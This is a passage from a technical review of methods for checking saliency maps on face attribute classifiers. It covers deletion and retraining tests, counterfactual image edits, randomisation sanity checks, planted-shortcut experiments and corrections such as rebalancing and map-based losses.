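Under blur, the two transformers and the two convolutional networks swap places in the ranking. Jia and colleagues call this a reversal, though the order within each pair stays the same. They suggest that blurring a patch can preserve part of a compact defect by spreading it over its neighbours, which penalises a map that locates the defect precisely. They prefer zero fill for wafers because zero already marks positions with no chip in the data, but black has no such meaning in an image of a face.

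RISE did best on all four networks, with a deletion area of about 0.1. It had an advantage because it builds its maps by setting parts of the image to zero, and the test removes parts the same way. On a second dataset, of photographed industrial products, its areas ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, worse than Grad-CAM on each of the three networks that used Grad-CAM. On the same dataset, Rollout on the transformer produced plausible maps that did badly on faithfulness. They overlapped best with the hand-drawn outlines of defects, with an IoU of 0.244 against at most 0.141 for Grad-CAM, but had the worst deletion area of the four pairings, at 0.770.

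The breast study is better evidence on whether rollout is better than Grad-CAM, because it ran both methods on the same transformer, while the main wafer comparison changes the network along with the method. Both studies support reporting the fill next to every deletion score and repeating the test with at least one other fill.

Neither study used faces, so their numbers do not show how well attention maps would do on a face attribute classifier.

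### Occlusion tests on faces

The closest test on faces concerns recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, computed gradient-based maps for nine recognition networks and 1,000 people. Covering the 1% of pixels that the maps ranked highest lowered the similarity score by 0.1148 on average, compared with 0.0286 for random positions. The maps therefore contain information about which pixels affect the networks' scores. But the top pixels were mostly near the centre of the face, while a random position may fall on hair or background. A stricter control would place the random patches near the centre too.

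For facial expressions, the mouth often matters most. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) covered parts of the face with skin colour to avoid sharp artificial edges. In its example, which shows a single person, covering the mouth lowered the happiness score considerably, and covering the eyes sometimes raised it. In *Confidence-Weighted Local Expression Predictions for Occlusion Handling in Expression Recognition* (2016), covering the mouth reduced the accuracy of a whole-face model from 91.5% to 25.4%.

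The survey *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* (2018) found that studies disagree on whether the mouth or the eyes matter more. In one study, covering the mouth had about the same effect as covering the eyes on one set of photographs, but a larger effect on another. An auditor of a Smiling classifier should therefore measure the effect on that classifier instead of relying on results from other studies.

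*Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation* (2020) describes a systematic way to run this check for attributes with no expected region. The researchers covered 32×32-pixel squares and full-width stripes of the image with the average of the training images and measured how much worse the predictions became. On one dataset, age estimates worsened most when the covered area was around the nose and eyes.

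CelebA attributes have been studied less. Mahbub and colleagues tested their network for partly hidden faces with different parts of each face missing. Without the lower part, accuracy fell for Smiling, No_Beard and Mouth_Slightly_Open but stayed nearly constant for most other attributes. They designed the network to handle missing parts, so an ordinary classifier might react differently. In Zhang and colleagues' lipstick experiment, hiding the mouth hardly changed the score, which is still the most informative occlusion result for a single attribute. None of these CelebA tests compared a map's ranking of regions with a random order.

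### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which tests networks on the same kind of damaged pictures they were trained on. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under examination, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered training images. The better the ranking, the more accuracy the new networks should lose.

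An artificial example shows why retraining matters. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

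For three common gradient methods, removing the highest-ranked pixels from three large image datasets lowered the retrained networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. One of these methods was Integrated Gradients, which Datta and colleagues used on faces. All three had appeared to work when the networks were not retrained. VarGrad and a closely related method did far better than random selection.

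Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) included it in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, and it was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth maps helped. When they smoothed their own method's maps, the method performed similarly to Grad-CAM, so a ROAR score partly reflects how smooth the maps are.

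ROAR is less suited to auditing one face classifier, because the retrained networks are different models. Suppose a lipstick classifier relies on the lips, and the auditor removes them from every photograph because a faithful map highlights them. A new network could learn to use eye make-up instead and be almost as accurate. ROAR would then give the map a poor score, even though the map correctly identified the region the original classifier used.

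The shape of the holes can also reveal the label. If the map marks a wide crescent on smiling faces and a smaller shape on the rest, a new network can learn to recognise the crescent-shaped hole. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 methods, Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

### Correcting for missing patches

Another approach takes less computation: it keeps the classifier and corrects its outputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example of the error they want to remove. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour fully visible.

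They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after random patches go black:

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of intact images that get answer c, and q_c is the share after the blackout. If a classifier answers "smiling" for 50% of intact images and 10% of the same images after the blackout, the bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If the shares did not change, the bias would be 0.

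Their correction, MCal, multiplies the model's logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They fit the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction for a damaged image matches the original prediction for the intact one, preferably with a separate fit for each fraction of patches hidden. Across medical images, text and tables, MCal often removed more of the bias than retraining the model or using attention masking.

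A face attribute with one logit s leaves only two numbers to fit, a and b:

corrected logit = a · s + b

The MCal correction can cancel a general drift towards "no", but as long as *a* is positive, it cannot change which of two damaged photographs has the higher logit. If an auditor uses two maps to choose which quarter of the same face to hide, the map that lowered the logit more before the correction will still do so afterwards. MCal can therefore make the size of a drop easier to interpret, but it cannot help if a black patch looks like a beard in one place and not in another.

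### Changing a feature and keeping the region

A removal test, like a map, shows where the evidence is but not which features provide it. Covering the mouth removes its shape, colour and any teeth at once. To separate their effects, the auditor has to change one feature and leave the rest of the region unchanged.

Suppose a lipstick classifier gives a face a logit of 5. Covering the mouth lowers the logit to 1, but recolouring the lips to a natural tone lowers it only to 4.5. The classifier's output depends heavily on whether the mouth is visible, but only slightly on lip colour.

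*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to a CelebA smile classifier. On real photographs, the classifier wrongly predicted a smile for 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without it. That gap could come from the make-up or from other traits shared by people who wear it. Editing the image ideally changes the make-up and leaves the rest of the face the same.

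They used a generative adversarial network, G, which turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic face. For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier to separate the codes of faces with and without it, and took the direction d that leads most directly from one side to the other. Adding d to a code adds the attribute to the face. The effect on the smile classifier f is

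sensitivity = average of [ f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) ]

Edits for youth, blond hair, stubble and heavy make-up changed the classifier's output even though the mouth looked nearly the same. A map could have shown that the classifier responds to something outside the mouth, but not that make-up or stubble was involved.

Editing images can also overturn a conclusion drawn from group accuracy. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied two gender classifiers that made the most errors on dark-skinned women in a set of politicians' portraits. In those portraits, skin colour was correlated with hair length, and almost no light-skinned women had short hair. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, with each set covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and a more masculine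 or feminine appearance.

On these faces, skin tone had no consistent effect on errors when the other properties stayed the same. Shorter hair led to more errors on women and made little difference on men. A developer who relied on the portraits might have collected more photographs of dark-skinned women, but the generated faces suggest that the training data lacked women with short hair. These results come from two classifiers and synthetic faces, so they do not rule out an effect of skin tone in other systems.

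### When an edit changes more than intended

Denton and colleagues say a score may change because the classifier responds to the edited feature or because the edit changed something else. Their make-up edits sometimes altered the hairstyle or added or removed a beard, because these features tend to occur together in CelebA and the generator had learned the association. They checked by eye that expressions stayed constant and called for larger tests with human raters.

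Balakrishnan and colleagues had the same problem with hair, because shortening it also made faces look more masculine. To avoid this, they chose a direction that changes the predicted hair length but not the other predicted attributes. For example, in two dimensions, let (1, 0) be the direction of shorter hair and (0.6, 0.8) the direction of a more masculine appearance. A step of length 1 towards shorter hair also moves the face 0.6 towards masculine. A step along (0.8, −0.6) still shortens the hair by 0.8, but changes masculinity by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

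The unwanted change disappeared from the researchers' examples, but the calculation controls only for what the linear predictors measure. They therefore asked five people to rate each attribute of every image, including realism, and used these ratings instead of the generator's settings. Raters saw a man in one image that had been generated to show a woman. The study needed about 520,000 ratings, and the researchers still suspected that they had failed to account for earrings.

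Newer diffusion models, which edit pictures by removing noise in steps, produce more realistic edits but have not solved this problem. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes earlier edits as too poor in quality, or too prone to unintended changes, for reliable fairness tests. The study used a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in photographs, then filtered the results. It deliberately allowed make-up to change too, so that the filter would not reject pictures for that reason alone. This may suit a study of fairness between the sexes, but an auditor could not use those pictures to tell whether a classifier responds to make-up or to the shape of the face.

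*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows how closely image edits can follow correlations in the training data. When its method, trained on CelebA, made a face more "male", it removed the make-up but kept the hair length. The researchers explain that CelebA contains men with long hair, while make-up is more strongly tied to the label. The method also tends to suppress edits that contradict the data's correlations, such as adding facial hair to a woman. An auditor of the Mustache attribute most needs images of these rare combinations. An older method used for comparison did add facial hair to women, but with visible flaws that could affect a classifier on their own.

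Researchers have proposed several automatic checks on image edits. For 480 pairs of edited photographs, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reports an average pixel difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. These figures rule out large changes to the background, but not a change of make-up or expression within the face. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) checks whether the person remains recognisable and whether reversing the edit restores the original picture. An edit that always changes lipstick and eye make-up together could pass both checks.

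An auditor can add a sham edit, which passes the photograph through the same software without requesting a change. If the logit still changes, the software itself is affecting the classifier's output. People who do not know the purpose of the edit can also rate whether anything else looks different.

An auditor may not need a generative model to test lipstick. Recolouring the pixels inside the lip mask leaves the eyes, skin and hair unchanged. The auditor can then recolour the eye make-up separately and compare how much each edit changes the logit. Hair length is harder to isolate, because shortening the hair uncovers ears, neck and background that the software has to fill in.

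## Checking that a map depends on what the model learned

A deletion test changes the photograph given to a fixed classifier. Another test changes what the classifier has learned and checks whether its maps for the same photographs change. If two classifiers reach their answers in different ways but produce the same map for a face, the map cannot be a good description of both.

Some researchers replace the classifier's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it learned. Others train two or more working classifiers on datasets that differ in one known shortcut. Using random weights requires no extra training, but comparing working classifiers is closer to the question an auditor wants to answer.

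### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on ImageNet and randomised its weights block by block, from the output back to the input. After each of the 17 steps, they recomputed the maps for the same photographs and compared them with the original network's maps. In a related test, they trained networks on small pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

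Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its sharp maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a model. On a portrait, an edge detector would outline the eyes, lips and hairline, which are the regions expected to matter for many attributes.

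For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the sign of each value. This method, like several others, roughly multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose three pixels have the values (0, 1, 5). Trained gradients of (2, 2, −1) give the products (0, 2, −5), and random gradients of (−1, −1, 1) give (0, −1, 5). The nonzero values in the two signed maps have opposite signs, but the absolute maps, (0, 2, 5) and (0, 1, 5), look nearly the same because the brightest pixel dominates both. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, while the outline of a bird remained visible in the absolute maps until much later in the randomisation.

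Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did. Smooth, coarse maps may score as similar even when their bright areas have moved.

### Criticism of the check

A map can also stay the same for a legitimate reason. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that in a picture of a single digit on a blank background, there is little to highlight except the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, so its map may resemble the correct one.

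Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's Guided Backprop map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed the check on these tasks. They concluded that the check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

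Cropped portraits pose the same difficulty because the face is a single large object in the middle. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) warns that a method could produce convincing maps just by marking the centre of the face. The paper's own method produced meaningless maps when its ResNet-50 had random weights, so the method does more than mark the centre. This result doesn't show that the original maps identified the right features.

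Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the check can rank methods in the wrong order. Guided Backprop and several forms of relevance propagation did badly on it, but clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

One cause is the similarity measure. SSIM compares two maps, A and B, patch by patch, and one of the factors in its formula is

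(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method produces only noise, its maps before and after randomisation are unrelated, so σ_AB is about zero and the similarity is very low. The method then gets an excellent score although its maps contain no information about the model. Plain gradients are noisy in many networks, which gives them an advantage.

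The other cause is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers do not respond to a plain backdrop, no later layer can make it matter, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful map must leave the backdrop dark in both cases. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed little.

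Researchers still use the check, but more cautiously. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one repair that reduces the effect of noise by averaging over samples and another that avoids biased similarity measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism and treats the check as one diagnostic among several. In a face audit, random networks are perhaps most useful as a baseline for region scores. If their maps put as much weight on the mouth as maps from the trained Smiling classifier do, the classifier's mouth score is not evidence that it learned to use the mouth.

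### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Passing the check shows only that a map differs between a trained network and a useless one. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked the harder question of whether a map differs between working networks that have learned to treat the same feature differently.

They added a translucent watermark near the top of photographs of cats and dogs. In the class-linked training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each. A third set had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each set and tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

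| Watermark in training | Tested with class-linked marks | Tested with balanced marks | Tested without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 confirms that the first group of networks relied on the watermark. The watermark did not help the balanced networks identify dogs during training, and their accuracy hardly varied.

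Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test photograph, once with the watermark and once without it. For each map, they calculated lift, as in the scoring of face regions, by dividing the average absolute importance of the pixels in the watermark's position by the average for the whole picture. Lift was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of which data the network had learned from. The next table shows how much of the variance in lift each factor explains.

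| Method | Mark present in the test image | Class-linked or balanced in training | All three training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The middle column matters most for an audit. Whether the watermark was a shortcut or a meaningless decoration explained at most 3% of the variance, so an auditor who saw it highlighted in a map could not have told which it was.

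The percentages somewhat understate the effect of training because they pool photographs with and without the mark. Suppose the lift is always 1 on unmarked photographs, but on marked ones it is 2.5 for class-linked networks and 2 for balanced ones. Training then changes the mark's importance by a quarter but explains only 3.7% of the pooled variance. But even on marked photographs alone, the researchers could barely see a difference between the distributions for the two kinds of network with most methods.

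The last column is higher because the maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without any watermarks. The maps may be right, since the accuracy of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the class-linked test photographs, which shows that the unfamiliar mark affected their predictions. A balanced network may also use the mark, since recognising it helps to subtract it from the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues wanted maps to highlight features that carry information about the class, but a map can fail that standard and still be faithful to a network that uses the mark in another way.

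Their result with inverted colours is harder to excuse. They repeated everything with images in which 0 meant white and 1 meant black, the reverse of the usual convention. The images contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε assigned to its area. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for networks trained on images with the watermark.

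Much of this comes from multiplying the gradient by pixel values. Suppose a pale pixel has the value 0.9 and the gradient g, giving a product of 0.9g. After inversion the pixel's value is 0.1, and a network that makes identical decisions has the gradient −g there, so the absolute product falls to a ninth of what it was. Integrated Gradients usually measures a pixel's contribution relative to an image of zeros, which is black before inversion and white after it. The relative importance of dark eyebrows and pale skin in such a map could therefore change just because the software stores colours differently.

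In a second experiment, the researchers linked the brightness of whole photographs to the choice between animals and vehicles. Networks trained with this link relied heavily on brightness, as their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Four of the five methods gave the brightness channel more importance on brighter photographs, regardless of what the network had learned. Only Deconvolution responded to changes in brightness mainly when brightness had helped predict the class in training.

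### Maps that do change with training

Grad-CAM gave a more encouraging result on Waterbirds. As the planted correlation between bird and background grew, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and the score for the background rose. Serianni and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks at each level of correlation, from 50% to 100%, and tested all of them on photographs in which the background matched the bird half the time.

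Because the test photographs stayed the same, the change must come from what the networks learned. Networks trained on the same data differed much less, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03. The starting point of 50% corresponds to the balanced watermark set, so this is the same kind of comparison in which the pixel-level methods showed so little difference.

Sarridis and colleagues tested *FaceX* by planting biases in face classifiers. They chose CelebA training photographs so that, for example, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. After training each classifier to predict gender or age, they ranked the 19 face regions by average Grad-CAM importance on balanced test photographs. Across the 12 classifiers, the region connected with the planted attribute had an average rank of 2.25, compared with an expected 10 for a region picked at random.

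That comparison is too favorable, because some of these regions rank highly even without a planted bias. The same paper reports rankings for two ordinary gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset balanced for gender and race. The table combines these rankings with the results for planted biases.

| Region | Bias planted in that region | Ordinary CelebA training | Ordinary FairFace training |
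|---|---|---|---|
| Lips | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Earrings | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Hair | 3 | 18 | 16 |

Only hair changed rank much when the bias was planted in CelebA. Lips already ranked first, and earrings ranked higher in the FairFace classifier than in the one with a planted earring bias. The planted biases were tested on a balanced subset of the photographs used for the other two columns, so small differences in rank mean little.

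The lips row is better evidence than the planted biases. On the same test faces, lips ranked first for the classifier trained on CelebA and thirteenth for the one trained on FairFace, so these maps clearly depend on the training data. But the two datasets differ in many ways, so we cannot attribute the change to lipstick alone.

*FaceX* also missed some planted features. For a gender classifier with a planted link to eyeglasses, the glasses ranked sixth, behind regions that included the eyes, eyebrows and nose. When Sarridis and colleagues planted two features at once, the higher-ranked of the two corresponding regions ranked 1.25 on average and the other 6.67. When the two features linked to gender were blond hair and smiling, the ranks were 1 and 11.

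The classifier may have needed only one of the shortcuts, in which case the map correctly left out the other. The researchers acknowledge that a network won't necessarily use a planted feature. They could have determined whether the classifier used both by adding or removing each feature in test photographs and measuring the change in the logit.

### Why the results differ

The successful experiments used Grad-CAM, unlike the watermark experiment. Grad-CAM works on a late layer, so raw brightness does not enter the map directly. Conspicuous features can still affect the map, since a sharp edge or an unusual object can also produce large activations. Running Grad-CAM on the watermark networks would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

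Taking absolute values of the contributions probably hid part of the difference between the watermark networks. For example, the mark might contribute +3 to the dog logit in a class-linked network, while in a balanced network different parts of the mark contribute +1.5 and −1.5. The signed totals are 3 and 0, but the absolute totals are both 3. Integrated Gradients had the same weakness in the 2018 tests. Taking the absolute value of the logit before running Grad-CAM does not cause this problem, because the map still separates evidence for the predicted answer from evidence against it.

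The size of the shortcut also affects how well a map can reveal it. A background covers most of a Waterbirds photograph, so a map that moves towards it must move away from the bird, and even a coarse grid can show that. The watermark's thin letters and lines cover 12% of the picture, and parts of the animal show through, so Grad-CAM would blur the two together. A glasses frame is more like the watermark than like a background, which may help explain why *FaceX* ranked the eyes and nose above it.

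The planted links also differed in strength. In the watermark data, the mark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80, so using the animal as well could still improve the networks' predictions. At a correlation of 100%, a Waterbirds network would not need to use the bird at all. A network that relies less on the planted cue should show a smaller change in its map.

Training classifiers at many correlation strengths would make these experiments easier to compare. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and trains a separate classifier on each version. Comparing the classifiers shows whether the importance of real features shrinks steadily as reliance on the block grows. A face auditor could do the same with lipstick by varying its correlation with the target label and keeping the test faces fixed.

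### Shortcuts that are missing from the photograph

All these tests need the shortcut to be in the photograph. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, studied a case where it was missing. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep, but not of cows, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell the animals apart. On test photographs without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. The Grad-CAM map for one such mistake mainly highlighted the sheep.

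The missing square caused the error, but a map of the photograph can't show a square that isn't there. Someone looking at that map might therefore wrongly conclude that the network had misidentified the animal's shape.

The arithmetic is the same for a face without lipstick. Suppose a classifier for the Male attribute computes

s = 2 − 4c

where c is the average activation of a channel that detects lipstick. On a face without lipstick, the channel is zero in every cell and the logit is 2, so the classifier predicts "male". Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's zeros by its weight, and the map is blank. On a face whose lipstick gives c = 1, the logit is −2 and the map from the absolute logit is bright at the mouth. The absence of lipstick decided the first prediction as surely as its presence decided the second, but only the second map shows that lipstick matters. Reversing the sign of the gradients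 cannot help the first map, because the channel is still zero.

A face differs from the sheep photographs in that bare lips are visible, so a network may also have a channel that responds to them, and that channel can appear in the map. Some networks may lack this channel, so a dark mouth on a bare-lipped face is not evidence that the classifier ignores lipstick.

The watermark networks showed the same asymmetry. In the class-linked data, the absence of a mark indicated a cat as strongly as its presence indicated a dog. But on unmarked photographs, the maps assigned only about average importance to the area where the mark would have appeared.

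The simplest remedy is to include test photographs that contain the suspected feature, or to add the feature to photographs that lack it. In the example, painting lipstick onto bare lips would lower the logit from 2 to −2. An auditor who examined only photographs of men would probably never see the shortcut in a map.

Bacha and George instead search the training photographs. For a given test photograph, they measure how similarly it and each training photograph would change the network's weights:

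similarity = cos(gradient of the test error, gradient of the training error)

Both gradients are taken with respect to the weights. Training photographs with a high similarity change the weights in a direction that also reduces the error on the test photograph. The researchers then compute how each pixel of such a training photograph affects the similarity. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training photographs showed sheep with the red square, and the resulting map highlighted the square. As the researchers increased the share of training photographs that contained the square, accuracy on sheep fell and the square's measured importance rose.

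The approach needs the training data and the correct label of the test photograph. A developer has both, but an outside auditor may have only the finished classifier.

### Whether people find shortcuts they were not told about

A map may contain a clue that nobody recognises. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

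They first confirmed that each network used its shortcut. They added the shortcut to images the network had not assigned to the linked class, and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% for every shortcut. The planted-bias tests in *FaceX* did not include this check.

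Someone who already suspected a visible tag could use the maps to find it, but the maps also produced false alarms. The table gives the average SSIM between the maps for tagged dog photographs and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
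| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the map from the network that ignored the tag was slightly closer to the ideal map than the one from the network that used it. This agrees with the watermark results and extends them to networks that the researchers had verified did not use the mark. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

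They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Some were warned about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for named concepts such as stripes, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table shows their median answer to whether they would recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

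| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method worked for participants who had not been warned, because none led them to reject the faulty classifier. People who saw maps did rate it lower, with a median of 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. Warning people who saw maps did not lower their median rating. Only concept scores combined with a warning brought the median down to 2.

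The study used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. People might do better with Grad-CAM or with region scores averaged over many faces. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that summing maps by region exposed a shortcut that barely affected accuracy. But *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that averaging assumes a shortcut stays in the same place, so it could miss a microphone or a photographer's logo that appears in different places across pictures.

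*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. This tests whether the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not whether a person would notice it. The 2022 figures are compatible with the EDS argument, since on hand X-rays without the tag, maps from the two kinds of network were only weakly similar for three of the four methods (SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39). Some of that difference may reflect noise in gradient maps, and an auditor with a single classifier has no clean network to compare it with.

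For visible shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues advise naming the suspected shortcut first, then computing maps on images that contain it, for the class it is linked to. To test whether a gender classifier uses lipstick, the auditor would map the evidence for "not male" in photographs of people wearing lipstick. The false alarms on dog photographs are a reason to compute the same maps for a classifier already known to ignore lipstick, if the auditor can train one.

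## Correcting the model and auditing it again

Suppose an audit suggests that a lipstick classifier relies on eye make-up, and a test with edited faces confirms it. The developer can rebalance the training photographs, penalise the network when its map highlights areas outside the mouth, train it to ignore a known confounder, or stop predicting the attribute.

| Response | What the developer needs |
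|---|---|
| Rebalance the data | Labels for the shortcut, and enough photographs of the rare combinations |
| Penalise the map outside the expected region | A region that people agree on, an outline of it in the training photographs, and a map method that has passed tests on this network |
| Train against a known confounder | Labels for the confounder, and evidence from edited faces that the classifier uses it |
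| Drop the attribute | Evidence that its labels are unreliable, or that no correction works well enough for the intended use |

### Rebalancing the photographs

Retraining the Grad-CAM paper's doctor-and-nurse classifier on a rebalanced set of pictures, still 250 per profession, raised its accuracy from 82% to 90% and changed its maps. In the paper's examples, the new maps highlighted white coats, a stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves instead of faces and hairstyles. There are only a few examples, but nothing in the training rewarded the network for producing such maps, so the change is evidence about what it learned.

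Face attributes are harder to balance. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens count only 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training set (*Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*). Balancing all 40 attributes would take equal numbers of photographs for each of the 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations. A developer can therefore balance only a few attributes and has to know which ones matter. If Blond_Hair has an unlabelled confounder, as Serianni and colleagues suspect, balancing the Male label may not remove it.

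### Steering the map towards a region

Training on maps is older than most face audits. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) traces the idea to Ross and colleagues, who penalised gradients outside regions that people had marked.

Yang and colleagues applied the idea to CelebA in 2019. A user who sees a lipstick map spread over the eyes draws a rectangle around the mouth on a template face. Software finds the same region in every photograph, and the network trains for one more epoch (one pass through the data) with the loss

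loss = w_a · (error on the labels) + w_g · (−ln IoU)

IoU is the overlap between the chosen region and the cells where the Grad-CAM map exceeds 0.5. Before weighting by w_g, the loss term is 0 for a perfect overlap, 0.69 for an IoU of 0.5 and 2.30 for an IoU of 0.1. For lipstick, w_g was five times w_a.

| Faces tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing_Lipstick, whole test set | 92.90% | 93.25% |
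| Lipstick without heavy make-up | 82.17% | 83.31% |
| High_Cheekbones, whole test set | 63.53% | 65.56% |
| High cheekbones without a smile | 47.41% | 61.33% |
| Double_Chin, whole test set | 84.18% | 84.79% |
| Double chin without the label Chubby | 81.77% | 86.45% |

On faces with lipstick but no heavy make-up, the correction removed only about one error in sixteen. The gains for the other two attributes were larger, but every face in the second row of each pair has the attribute, so a network could improve there by predicting the attribute more often. Yang and colleagues did not report results for faces with heavy make-up and no lipstick, where the shortcut should cause false positives. They also did not include a control network trained for the extra epoch without the map term.

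One comparison network was trained only on images of the mouth region. Its maps stayed on the mouth, but its accuracy was 56.88%. Another was trained on those images mixed with the ordinary photographs and reached 93.14%, almost the same as the network with the map loss, although the other make-up still affected it. How well a map matched the mouth was therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier worked.

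Map losses also need region annotations, which *AIM* (2025) describes as potentially expensive and imperfect. The map term needs a suitable weight too. In medical images, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) found in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* that explanation quality depended on this weight and involved a trade-off.

### Training against a known confounder

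A developer who can name the confounder doesn't need to decide where the correct evidence should be. De Coninck and colleagues look for the image regions that reveal the confounder and hide them during training. To find these regions, they train a small classifier to predict an attribute of the whole photograph from a single 32×32-pixel patch. If the classifier is confident, the patch contains information about the attribute. The resulting map describes the data rather than any particular model. They made maps for FairFace and CelebA but tested the correction only on CelebA.

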